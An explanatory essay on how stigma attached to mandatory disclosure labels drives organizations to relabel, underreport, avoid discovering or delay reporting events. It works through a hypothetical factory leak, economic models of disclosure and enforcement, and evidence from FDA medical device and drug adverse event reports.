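# How stigma attached to a disclosure label changes what organizations report

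## What is a disclosure label, and when does it carry a stigma?

A disclosure label is the named category under which a rule requires an organization to report an event or a finding. Many laws require organizations to tell a government agency, their investors or the public when something has gone wrong, and most of these laws sort events into such categories. A maker of heart valves reports a "death", an employer logs a "recordable injury", a listed company announces a "material cybersecurity incident", and a carmaker conducts a "recall". Artificial intelligence has recently gained its own labels, such as the "critical safety incident" that California requires developers of the most capable models to report, and the European Union's "serious incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

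Governments want reports of adverse events mainly for the information in them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event reporting as a way for regulators to find out about past harms and unanticipated risks. This works only if organizations report the events and label them correctly. Some labels damage the organizations that use them, which gives those organizations a reason to call the event something else, avoid looking for it, or report it at a convenient time.

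### The parts of a reporting rule

In a hypothetical case, a valve fails at a solvent factory and 140 kilograms of vapor drift over the fence. Under local law, an unplanned escape of 100 kilograms or more is a "release". The factory must report it within 24 hours, and the environmental agency posts it in a public database. Vapor that escapes during planned servicing is a "maintenance event", which goes into a yearly file that few people open. The factory had planned to service that valve the following week. The leak is plainly a release under this law, but the manager writing the report can see how the "maintenance event" label could be made to fit.

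American law has close relatives of both headings, and they show what a reporting rule consists of.

Under the part of the U.S. Code headed *Designation of additional hazardous substances* and the section after it, the person in charge of the facility has the duty to report. In Texas, the duty falls on the owner or operator. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Emissions Event Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2014) gives the operator 24 hours from discovering an event to determine whether it is reportable. The operator, who has the most to lose from the label, therefore makes the first decision about it.

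The trigger is the set of facts that requires an organization to report. For a federal "release", the trigger is that a hazardous substance has escaped in at least a listed quantity and the person in charge knows it. A separate federal law, *Emergency notification* in the U.S. Code, exempts releases that expose only people on the site, so whether it covers a given weight of vapor can depend on whether the wind carries the vapor off the site.

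Texas uses the label "emissions event", which the Texas Health & Safety Code's *Assessment of Emissions Due to Emissions Events* defines as an upset, or unscheduled maintenance, startup or shutdown, that results in unauthorized emissions. Scheduled maintenance is a separate category with its own duties. An earlier Texas rule, in a version that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved in 2005, generally required ten days' notice before planned work that would emit more than the threshold. The state can also give an event the more severe label "excessive", which is meant for particularly bad releases. According to the Environmental Integrity Project (2023), an advocacy group, this designation brings extra requirements aimed at preventing a repeat.

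A rule also needs a deadline, an audience and a penalty. The federal deadline is "immediately", while Texas allows 24 hours for a first notice and two weeks for a full account. Federal reports go to the National Response Center, which passes them to other agencies and to the governor of any affected state. Texas puts its reports in a searchable public database. Failing to notify the federal government, or knowingly giving it false information, can bring up to three years in prison. Under the same statute, prosecutors cannot use a notice against the person who reported it in a criminal case, except for perjury or a false statement. That protection removes some of the legal risk of reporting but does not change the label's name.

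### What the name itself costs

Suppose the factory files its leak as a release. Some of the consequences come from the facts, since neighbors with headaches would resent the factory whatever the leak was called. Others are legal, such as fines, an inspection, or perhaps a lawsuit, and these can deter reporting even if the label carries no stigma. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), for instance, observes that organizations unsure of their liability may hold back from documenting and sharing AI incidents.

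Label stigma is whatever remains: the cost an organization bears because of the name of the category, beyond what the facts and the legal duties would cost it anyway. One can write it as a difference:

label stigma = cost of reporting under the actual name − cost of reporting the same facts, to the same audience, with the same legal duties, under a neutral name

If the agency renamed "release" as "category B emission" and changed nothing else, any softening in how the factory's customers and neighbors reacted would show how much stigma the old label carried. If they reacted just as before, the old label carried none, however large the fines. Nobody can run this experiment cleanly because new names usually come with new duties, which is why much of the evidence is difficult to interpret.

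Research on organizations offers the most useful account of why a label can do harm even after the facts are known. Devers, Dewett and colleagues (2009), in *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, define an organizational stigma as a label that leads a particular group of people to see the organization as deeply flawed and as an example of a discredited type. They contrast this with reputation, which belongs to one firm and rests on that firm's own record. In their account, the process starts when someone judges a practice illegitimate and takes it as evidence of what the organization is like in general, rather than as a one-off. That person then labels the organization and tries to get others to use the label. The label doesn't always spread through the group, but it is more likely to when the act looks severe and the organization looks able to have prevented it.

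Applied to the factory, the theory suggests that readers of the database may see "release" and class the factory with the polluters without reading as far as "140 kilograms, one valve, fixed by morning". It also suggests that the harm will vary a good deal with the audience. Devers and colleagues note that labor activists condemned Wal-Mart while many customers and analysts admired it, and that the stigma once attached to corporate bankruptcy in the United States had nearly vanished by the time they wrote. A label may therefore hurt a company with its neighbors but not matter to its bank. However, the paper offers propositions and illustrations but no measurements, and it concerns stigma attached to whole organizations, which is more serious than a single database entry.

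Two rulings in one American court case come closer to separating the effect of a label's name from that of the rest of the disclosure. A 2010 law required listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups lived partly off the trade. Some companies then had to state that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule on several administrative grounds and lost on all of them, but its free-speech claim concerned only those words, as the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2014), recorded. The court struck down the wording and left the rest of the reporting duty standing. It called the phrase "a metaphor that conveys moral responsibility for the Congo war" and said that companies could have described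 their products in their own language, or the government could have published its own list. After a rehearing, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's second opinion (2015) agreed with the manufacturers that making a company condemn itself in public is an especially effective way to stigmatize it. One judge dissented, seeing an ordinary disclosure duty of the kind that issuers of securities routinely face.

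The case is good evidence that companies can object to a name while accepting the underlying facts. It is weaker evidence of how much the name harms them, because lawyers choose the objection most likely to win and no one put a figure on the harm.

The older case concerned used motor oil. EPA had proposed to list it as a "hazardous waste", but in 1986 it declined to list oil bound for recycling, on the ground that the stigma of the name would discourage people from recycling it. The agency argued that it could regulate the oil just as strictly either way, so only the name would differ. On paper, this is very close to the renaming experiment. But in *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit found that when Congress wrote the listing provision in 1984, only listing brought in state enforcement and criminal penalties. Congress closed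 that gap in 1986, but the court relied on what the 1984 Congress had understood, and held that the statute did not let EPA consider stigma at all. It therefore never had to decide whether the stigma was real. So even where a regulator believed that two categories differed only in name, they also differed in their legal history.

### What the factory can do about the leak

In the valve example, the manager can report honestly by filing the 140 kilograms as a release within the 24-hour deadline and accepting the consequences.

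He can also relabel the leak. Relabeling is reporting or recording a true event under a milder category than the rule calls for. Here, he would enter the leak as a maintenance event because the valve was due for service. Every number in the entry may be correct. Texas lawmakers seem to have anticipated this. Their statute treats large emissions from maintenance as scheduled only if the operator has supplied any notice or report the state requires and the actual emissions stay close to the estimate. Under an older Texas rule, unannounced maintenance emissions above the threshold counted as a reportable "upset". A wrong heading does not prove a bad motive. Sidhu and colleagues point out that reasonable parties may classify the same AI incident differently, and they could also disagree about a valve that fails a week before its service.

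Underreporting is leaving out events that meet the trigger. An organization can do this crudely, by filing nothing, or more subtly, by settling on an estimate of 95 kilograms, just under the threshold, when an honest calculation gives 140.

Avoided discovery happens earlier, often long before there is any leak to hide. The organization doesn't test, monitor or investigate, so it never learns of anything it would have to report. Our factory might have decided two years ago not to put a vapor sensor on that line. The decision saved money, and perhaps nobody mentioned reporting at the time. But the federal duty starts with knowledge and the Texas deadline runs from discovery, so a factory that never notices the vapor never has to choose a heading. This may be the hardest response to detect from outside, because it leaves no false document.

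With strategic timing, an organization reports the event under its proper name but chooses when to report it so that fewer people notice or the penalty is smaller. The manager could file late on the Friday before a holiday, or let the engineers spend ten days working out the quantity and then date the "discovery" from the day they finished.

An organization can combine these responses, and it may drift into several of them without anyone deciding to deceive. Whether they benefit the organization depends partly on what outsiders infer from a missing report.

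Lawmakers hope the factory will dislike the word "release" so much that it buys better valves. That would be a real effect, meaning a change in the underlying harm rather than in what organizations report. Stigma can do good this way, and some disclosure laws deliberately rely on it. But better valves and worse reporting can look identical in the database, because both can lower the number of reported releases.

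### Why a falling count is hard to read

Suppose the factory runs 500 batches a year and 4 percent of them leak more than 100 kilograms. That makes 20 leaks. Its staff notice 80 percent of them, report every one they notice, and file them all as releases, so the public database shows 16. The count is a product:

releases on file = batches × leaks per batch × share noticed × share reported × share filed as "release"

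The next year the database shows 8. Halving any one of the five factors gives that result.

| What changed | Batches | Leaks | Noticed | Reported under any heading | Filed as "release" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 500 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Better valves | 500 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lower production | 250 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Avoided discovery | 500 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Underreporting | 500 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
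| Relabeling | 500 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these years apart. Late reporting can produce the same figure for a while, if eight of the sixteen reports slip into January. To distinguish these cases, an outsider also needs the production figures, readings from an air monitor that the factory doesn't control, or the number of maintenance events, which would have jumped by eight if the factory had relabeled.

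The number of reports can reflect how much an organization produces as well as how much harm it causes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that raw incident counts do not separate more harmful AI systems from more widely deployed ones, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. An organization can also reduce its exposure to escape the label. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which wrote the conflict-minerals rule, acknowledged that companies could avoid preparing a report by buying only from suppliers outside the region. Each company that did so reduced the number of reports, but whether this also reduced violence was disputed. The D.C. Circuit cited accounts of Congolese miners losing their work and drifting toward the armed groups, noted that other observers expected the rule to help, and concluded that its benefits were unproven.

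Rising counts mislead in the same way. If the factory puts a sensor on every line and reports everything they detect, its total rises from 16 to 20 even though it leaked as often as the year before. It will then look worse in the public database than a competitor that leaks just as much but has no sensors.

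## Why would an organization avoid a label when reporting is mandatory?

A factory that keeps a leak out of the "release" column benefits only if outsiders then think better of it than they would if the leak were listed there. A well-known result in economics, called unraveling, implies that they shouldn't. If people know that a company has information and could prove it at no cost, they should take its silence to mean the worst, so hiding the information would gain the company nothing. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the result to several papers, including Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

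### Silence as bad news

Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each owner can post the certificate on the door or leave it off, but cannot forge one. Customers first assume that a restaurant with no certificate on the door is average, a 3. The owners with a 4 and a 5 would be underrated, so they post. The remaining three scores average 2, so the owner with the 3 posts as well. The last two average 1.5, so the owner with the 2 posts, and only the worst restaurant is left without a certificate on the door.

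Yet Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants do not post their grades unless a law requires it. The reasoning can fail at several steps.

Disclosure may be costly, an idea economists associate with a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. If posting a score costs the equivalent of 0.6 hygiene points, the owner with the 3 still posts, because posting raises customers' estimate of his score from 2 to 3. The owner with the 2 would gain only 0.5, so he doesn't post, and customers can't tell him from the owner with the 1. Label stigma acts like such a cost. A company might be willing to tell its neighbors about a small leak but say nothing if the only way to tell them is to announce a "release".

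Outsiders may also doubt whether the company knows anything, which is the friction in a 1985 paper by Dye. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, build on it. In their model, firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with probability p a firm has learned nothing about its own value. Investors cannot distinguish the ignorant firms from the secretive ones. When no rule requires disclosure, a firm that knows its value hides it if the value is below

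(√p − p) / (1 − p)

If every firm is informed, p is zero, the threshold is zero, and unraveling is complete. If a quarter of firms know nothing, informed firms worth less than one-third don't disclose. Firms that avoid discovering their own problems therefore also make it easier for others to hide theirs. When more factories lack vapor sensors and don't know about their leaks, a factory that does know can more easily pass as one of them. Jin and colleagues cite a related argument, by Matthews and Postlewaite, that sellers may choose not to test a product so that nobody can later demand the results.

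Even when disclosure is free and everyone knows the company has the information, people may be too trusting of silence. Jin and colleagues tested this at a Harvard Business School laboratory. The 2018 revision of their paper describes a game that 324 people played in randomly matched pairs for 45 rounds. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a closer guess and senders earned more for a higher one, so a sender with a 2 was in much the same position as the restaurant owner with a poor grade. If unraveling worked, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1.

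Senders reported more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s and about 81 percent of the 3s, but only 44.5 percent of the 2s and 11 percent of the 1s. In the sessions where players kept one role throughout and got no feedback, the numbers senders withheld averaged 1.73, while receivers guessed 2.24 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by not reporting it. When the experimenters asked afterwards, senders estimated receivers' guesses fairly accurately. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the chance that a withheld number was middling. Many people who were naive as receivers had played shrewdly as senders. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not noticeably reduce receivers' losses.

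Receivers guessed better when players learned the true number after every round. In those sessions, their guesses about silent senders fell to about 1.5 over the last 15 rounds, almost exactly the true average. Showing players a summary of how often senders had reported each number had no measurable effect. However, Jin and colleagues had reported in their first draft, based mainly on 212 students at New York University, that such a summary improved guesses, so the evidence on published summaries is mixed.

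People who read an emissions database rarely learn what a missing report would have contained, so they are more like the players who got no feedback. Still, the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. The senders in the experiment could also only withhold information, whereas a company can report a leak under a false label, which readers are probably less likely to suspect than a missing report.

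Bertomeu (2022), in *Disclosure Paternalism*, argues that mandatory disclosure can leave investors worse at guessing what a silent firm is worth. In his model, investors price a silent firm at what silent firms turned out to be worth in the previous period. As long as a mandate works perfectly, only firms with no information stay silent. Those firms are average, so investors learn to treat silence as harmless. Firms then find another way to record the event, one the rule does not cover, which is close to relabeling.

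Suppose again that values run evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of firms are uninformed. Investors used to the mandate pay 0.5 for a silent firm, so every informed firm worth less than 0.5 now stays silent, and silent firms are worth only 0.35 on average. After losing money, investors pay 0.35 in the next period, and the price soon settles near one-third, the threshold that Dye's friction produces without any mandate. In Bertomeu's account, people who rely on a rule that has worked well for years are especially easy to fool when companies find a way around it.

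### Reporting under the threat of inspection

Mandatory reporting also brings inspectors and penalties. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when these will induce someone to confess, and among their opening examples is the federal duty to report releases of hazardous substances. A violator who confesses pays r. One who keeps quiet faces an inspection with probability p and, if inspected, pays s. A violator who cares only about the average cost confesses when

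r ≤ p × s

With a one-in-five chance of inspection and a penalty of 10, a company will report as long as reporting costs it 2 or less. The agency benefits from setting that cost at 2. Violators pay as much on average as before, so the law deters them just as well, and the agency no longer has to inspect those who report.

Label stigma, which Kaplow and Shavell do not consider, adds a cost that the agency does not set:

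r + label stigma ≤ p × s

If an agency fines a factory 2 units for a reported leak and the word "release" does harm equal to 1 more, the factory will hide the leak. The agency can get the factory to report by cutting the fine to 1. But if the harm from the word equals 2.5, the factory will hide the leak even if the agency waives the fine, because that harm alone exceeds the expected penalty for hiding it. The agency then has to inspect more often, punish concealment more heavily, or reduce the harm from the label.

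Kaplow and Shavell also extend the model to several violations of differing harm, and there the mild admissions are the ones that need checking. Nobody gains by confessing to something worse than the truth, so inspectors can leave alone anyone who admits to a violation in the most heavily penalized category. For an admission that carries a penalty of r, the best chance of inspection is

(highest penalty for an admission − r) / (s − r)

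If s is 10 and the highest penalty for an admission is 5, the agency should inspect half of those who admit to nothing, three-eighths of those who admit to a violation with a penalty of 2, and none of those who admit to the worst violation. By this reasoning, the environmental agency should inspect reported "maintenance events" more often than reported releases.

Under the best version of Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, everyone reports truthfully, but in practice some people don't. The two suggest that the discount for confessing may be too small, that some people underestimate the risk or don't realize they have violated anything, and that others know inspectors are unlikely to find them. They add that the discount is often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below 100 percent. A wrong or missing report can therefore come from a rational calculation or from a firm that did not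 know its chemical was on the list.

All of this assumes that the company has already found the event. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that when the law holds a company liable for whatever its employees do, monitoring them prevents some violations but also uncovers others for which the government can then punish the company.

Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the authorities learn of one in ten, and the company pays a penalty of 10 for each one discovered. The company expects to pay 10 a year. A monitoring program cuts the violations to six, but its records let the authorities learn of four in ten. The expected penalty rises to 24 a year, so the company is better off without the program even if monitoring is free. Doubling the penalty for each violation raises the extra amount the company expects to pay with the program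 from 14 to 28.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without changing the odds of detection, from policing measures, which raise those odds. A penalty gives the factory a good reason to buy better valves, since it owes nothing for a leak that never happens, but can also be a reason not to buy a vapor sensor, which makes leaks more likely to be detected. They recommend high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report, though even a company that does all three would still owe a substantial amount. They judged that neither the federal sentencing guidelines nor the privileges that many states gave to environmental audits created the right incentives.

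Penalties may discourage internal monitoring most when they threaten the company's survival. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on the whole firm might have this effect in professional firms, and they cite the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of what a conviction can do.

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is hard to apply to stigma, because a court can reduce the fine of a factory that looked for its own leaks but cannot make the neighbors think better of the factory for looking.

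### A worked model of relabeling

A small model combines stigma with the risk of inspection and shows how a label can get worse as companies avoid it. The numbers are illustrative.

In a simple model, companies have events whose severity, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule requires the label for every event above 0.5, which is half of all events. A company that uses the label loses 2 to stigma. A company that files the event under a milder heading avoids the stigma, but the agency catches it with probability 2(x − 0.5). That probability is zero at a severity of 0.5, 20 percent at 0.6, and 100 percent at 1, because an inspector can easily dispute a mild heading on a disaster but will struggle to dispute one on a borderline case. A company that is caught loses 10 in total.

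The expected cost of relabeling an event is therefore

2(x − 0.5) × 10 = 20(x − 0.5)

and the company relabels whenever this is less than the stigma:

20(x − 0.5) < 2, which means x < 0.6

Reporting an event of severity 0.55 honestly costs the company 2, while relabeling it costs only 1 on average, so the company relabels it. At 0.7, relabeling would cost 4 on average, so the company uses the proper label. Companies therefore relabel every event between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a fifth of the events that should carry the label.

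People form their view of a label from the events they associate with it, which a fixed stigma of 2 doesn't account for. Suppose readers see the label but not x, and treat every labeled event as typical of its kind. Let m be the mean severity of the events that companies file under the label, and let the stigma equal 8m − 4. If all companies are honest, labeled events range in severity from 0.5 to 1, m is 0.75, and the stigma is 2, as before.

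But at a stigma of 2, some companies will dishonestly relabel events below 0.6. The events that keep the label then range from 0.6 to 1, with a mean of 0.8, so the stigma rises to 2.4. At that level, companies benefit from relabeling events up to 0.62, which raises the mean again.

| Step | Companies relabel events below | Share of due events relabeled | Mean severity under the label | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
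| Honest labeling | none | 0% | 0.75 | 2 |
| First response | 0.6 | 20% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Second response | 0.62 | 24% | 0.81 | 2.48 |
| Third response | 0.624 | 24.8% | 0.812 | 2.496 |
| Where it settles | 0.625 | 25% | 0.8125 | 2.5 |

Each step is a fifth the size of the one before, so the process comes to rest. To find the resting point directly, call the cutoff c. Labeled events lie between c and 1, so their mean is (1 + c)/2 and the stigma is

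8 × (1 + c)/2 − 4 = 4c

At the cutoff, a company is indifferent between the two headings:

20(c − 0.5) = 4c, which gives c = 0.625

The stigma settles at 2.5, and companies relabel a quarter of the events that should carry the label. The penalty for using the label is then 25 percent higher than it would be if every company used it honestly, even though no event has become more harmful. The companies that follow the rule bear this extra penalty. A company that correctly labels an event of severity 0.65 is now treated as if the severity were 0.81.

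Relabeling also raises the mean severity of both groups, because the relabeled events are milder than the rest of the labeled group but worse than anything that belongs under the mild heading. The mild heading's mean rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. Someone who followed only the two averages would wrongly conclude that accidents of both kinds were getting worse.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

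The spiral requires readers to judge events by their label. If readers instead looked up each event's severity and penalized the company by 8(x − 0.5), the average penalty for honest reporting would still be 2. But no company would relabel an event, because the penalty would be less than the relabeling cost of 20(x − 0.5). Companies relabel borderline events because the label gives them the average stigma of much worse ones. A regulator might therefore reduce relabeling by printing the quantity next to the word "release", provided that people read it.

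The spiral also requires readers to keep trusting the mild heading as organizations report worse events under it. If readers penalized that heading for the rise in its mean severity, at the same rate of 8 per unit, the extra penalty for using the label would stay at 2 and the cutoff would return to 0.6. The behavior of receivers in Jin and colleagues' study suggests that most audiences are not that alert, at least without regular feedback.

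Companies relabel mild events first because those are the hardest to catch. If the agency caught every relabeled event with the same probability, say 15 percent, the expected penalty would be 1.5 at any severity. That is less than the stigma of 2, so companies would relabel everything. At 25 percent, the expected penalty would exceed the stigma and they would relabel nothing. In Franke and Simons's model, the chance of detection also grows with distance from the threshold and, much as in the worked model, the worst firms comply while those nearest the threshold hide. With detection at the highest intensity their model allows and a penalty equal to the damage, half of the informed firms that must disclose still hide.

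Franke and Simons also find that increasing detection is more effective than increasing penalties. In the worked model, the two have the same effect because only their product matters, and doubling either one cuts the relabeled share from a quarter to a ninth. The results differ because a firm caught in Franke and Simons' model must reveal its true value as well as pay. If a company caught relabeling in the worked model had to bear the stigma on top of the fine of 10, better detection would make both more likely, while a bigger fine would not increase the stigma.

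The outcome depends a good deal on how sharply people react as the label worsens. A stigma of 32m − 22 also equals 2 when everyone is honest, but it rises more steeply, so each step is four-fifths the size of the one before instead of one-fifth. The cutoff moves from 0.6 to 0.68 to 0.744 and keeps climbing toward 1, where no events carry the label. The assumption that severities are evenly spread affects the totals more than the logic. With a fixed stigma of 2, the cutoff is 0.6 whatever the spread, but if most events cluster just above the line, as minor accidents probably do, companies will relabel far more than a fifth of them.

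Now suppose the regulator applies the label more widely, by lowering the line from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of detection grows from the new line at the same rate. The condition at the cutoff becomes

20(c − 0.4) = 4c, which gives c = 0.5

The label now covers milder events, so it sounds less alarming. The stigma falls from 2.5 to 2, and companies relabel a sixth of the events that should carry the label instead of a quarter. The events they relabel are all between 0.4 and 0.5, so everything the old rule was supposed to cover now carries the label.

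This works only if readers notice that the label's meaning has changed. If they don't, the stigma stays at 2.5 and companies relabel events from 0.4 to 0.525, as many as before. Franke and Simons' model gives a less hopeful result because it does not include a label becoming milder. When the mandate widens, the share of covered firms that hide stays the same, so the number hiding rises as more firms are covered.

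Widening the label has a drawback even when it succeeds. If the regulator lowers the threshold to zero, the stigma in the worked model disappears and nobody relabels, but the label covers every event, so the neighbors can't use it to judge how bad any event was. The label also no longer gives the factory a reason to buy better valves.

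## How do makers of drugs and medical devices classify and time reports of harm?

American makers of drugs and medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about patients their products may have harmed. A device report has a category, such as "death" or "malfunction", and a written account of what happened. The FDA publishes most of these reports, so researchers can look for relabeling directly by comparing the category with the account.

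### What companies have to report

According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a device maker must file a report when it learns that one of its products may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. It generally has 30 days to report, but only five working days when action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the FDA's database doesn't show which reports had the shorter deadline.

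The 30-day deadline is the same for deaths, injuries and malfunctions. But in the European Union, a manufacturer has 10 days to report a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. Choosing a milder category there therefore also gives the manufacturer more time.

Drug makers have 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. "Unexpected" means the drug's official prescribing information doesn't mention the reaction. The duty covers any such event associated with the drug's use, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the drug caused it. A device maker, by contrast, must judge the cause, which leaves it more room to decide that an event falls outside the rule.

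Individual doctors and patients may report harm to the FDA but don't have to. Most doctors seem not to, even though they have no product to protect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45 percent had come across a device-related adverse event, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. For drugs, *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. These figures don't count against manufacturers, who can't forward reports they never receive.

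Essure, a permanent birth control implant, is a different case because the manufacturer had received the complaints. MedTech Dive reports that 32,000 women told the company about adverse events between 2002 and 2013, and that the FDA received 1,023 reports. Some of those complaints may not have required a report, but the company, unlike the surgeon, had a legal duty to check.

### Deaths in other categories

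The category can affect whether FDA analysts read a report. Madris Kinard (formerly Tomes) used to be an FDA manager and now runs a company that sells software for searching the device database. She told MassDevice, for *Abbott, Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths*, that analysts read death reports first, then injuries, then malfunctions, and may never get to all the injury and malfunction reports. She also said that the FDA can't correct a category and has to ask the company to resubmit the report. She estimated that by 2021 the FDA was receiving about 150,000 reports a month, more than twice as many as in 2014.

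The FDA disputes part of this, stating in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that it reviews every device report. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports in *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds* that, according to the agency, staff manually review every report that notes a death but lack the capacity to do this for most others. The two statements could both be true if "review" sometimes means less than a person reading the whole account.

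Kaplow and Shavell's model implies nearly the reverse of the FDA's approach, with the mildest admissions checked most. The FDA has good reason to start with deaths, because it is mainly looking for dangerous devices, not dishonest reports. But when a company files a death as a malfunction, an analyst is less likely to learn of the death soon, or at all.

In 2019, Meier and colleagues looked for patient deaths that had been reported as injuries or malfunctions for two heart-valve devices, Abbott's MitraClip and Edwards Lifesciences' Sapien 3. According to MassDevice, they searched the written accounts in injury and malfunction reports for terms such as "expired", "passed away" and "autopsy", and left out unclear cases. They found that 97 of 392 death reports for the MitraClip (24.7 percent) and 217 of 1,238 for the Sapien 3 (17.5 percent) had been filed in one of these milder categories.

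Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, extended the search to every device in the database. Their software looked through reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases that suggested a death, and picked out 290,141. Of these, 151,145 already had the category "death", which left about 139,000 with another category or none. The team then read a random 1,000 reports that were not classified as deaths, and in 23 percent of them the patient had died. Applied to all 139,000, that rate gives about 31,552 deaths in other categories. As a share of all the deaths found, this is

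31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145) = 17 percent

Of the suspicious-looking reports, 23 percent turned out to describe a death. ICIJ mistakenly gave that figure as the share of deaths classified as something other than a death, which was 17 percent.

The FDA replied that the word "death" in a report doesn't make "death" the right category. It said many of the reports concerned high-risk devices used in very sick patients, who may have died of their illness. Under its guidance, a report belongs under "death" only if the reporter believes that the device caused the death or may have been a factor in it. Lalani and colleagues add that the category also applies when the cause of death is unknown.

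This reply is serious, because the study counted patients who died whether or not the device might have contributed. Some of the 31,552 reports were probably in the right category, so 17 percent overestimates how often companies relabel deaths, unless the software missed many deaths described in different terms.

However, the FDA's explanation doesn't rule out relabeling. As in the worked model, borderline events are the easiest to relabel, and the death of a very sick patient with a high-risk device in place is borderline. Honest and self-serving judgments would therefore produce much the same pattern, and manufacturers, who file more than 95 percent of the reports, make these judgments.

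Companies also sometimes choose a more serious category than the report supports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices that use machine learning and found only two in the "death" category, both about the same brand of blood glucose monitor. Both written accounts said the death was unrelated to the device. A company trying to avoid the "death" label would probably not have used it in these cases, so at least some wrong categories come from confusion about the rule.

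### Late reports about devices

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. They covered about 4.4 million initial reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or impossible dates, such as an FDA receipt date earlier than the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event.

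BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a count of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that count includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5 percent, were demonstrably late.

If the word "death" made companies hesitate, one would expect reports of deaths to be late more often than the rest. The counts in the press release point the other way:

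| Category of device report | All reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

The comparison is rough because a few companies with huge numbers of late reports can dominate the totals for injuries and malfunctions. It also leaves out deaths that companies filed under another category. Still, nothing in it suggests that device makers were especially slow to submit the reports they labeled as deaths.

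Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent) together accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports. Late reports tended to arrive in large batches. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes one glucose monitor that accounted for 7 percent of them, or roughly 42,000. Its manufacturer sent other reports on time throughout the study period, but all the late ones arrived in the month the company recalled the device.

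This looks like strategic timing, though a company preparing for a recall may also search its files and find events it had missed. Everhart told AHCJ in *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that the batches suggested companies were sitting on information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

Becton Dickinson offered an explanation of this kind. It said that after an inspection in March 2020 it searched 2 million service records going back to 2018, and that the late reports came from this search, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, the company had failed for up to two years to recognize reportable events in its own records, which is more a failure to find events than a delay in reporting them. The search would also have put Becton Dickinson at the top of the list. A competitor with equally poor records that never searched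 them would have had no late reports, and one that left the date blank would have been counted in the 15.5 percent.

### Late reports about drugs

Drug makers were more often late in reporting deaths than other serious and unexpected events. In a study published in 2015, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million reports of such events that companies sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. About 10 percent missed the 15-day deadline. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, companies reported 88.3 percent of events involving a death on time, compared with 90.7 percent of the others.

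Although the gap is only 2.4 percentage points, about 8,300 of the 40,464 late death reports would have arrived on time if companies had reported deaths as promptly as other serious events. The gap was relatively wider for long delays. Based on the published percentages, about 5.3 percent of death reports took more than 90 days, compared with 4.1 percent of reports of other serious events.

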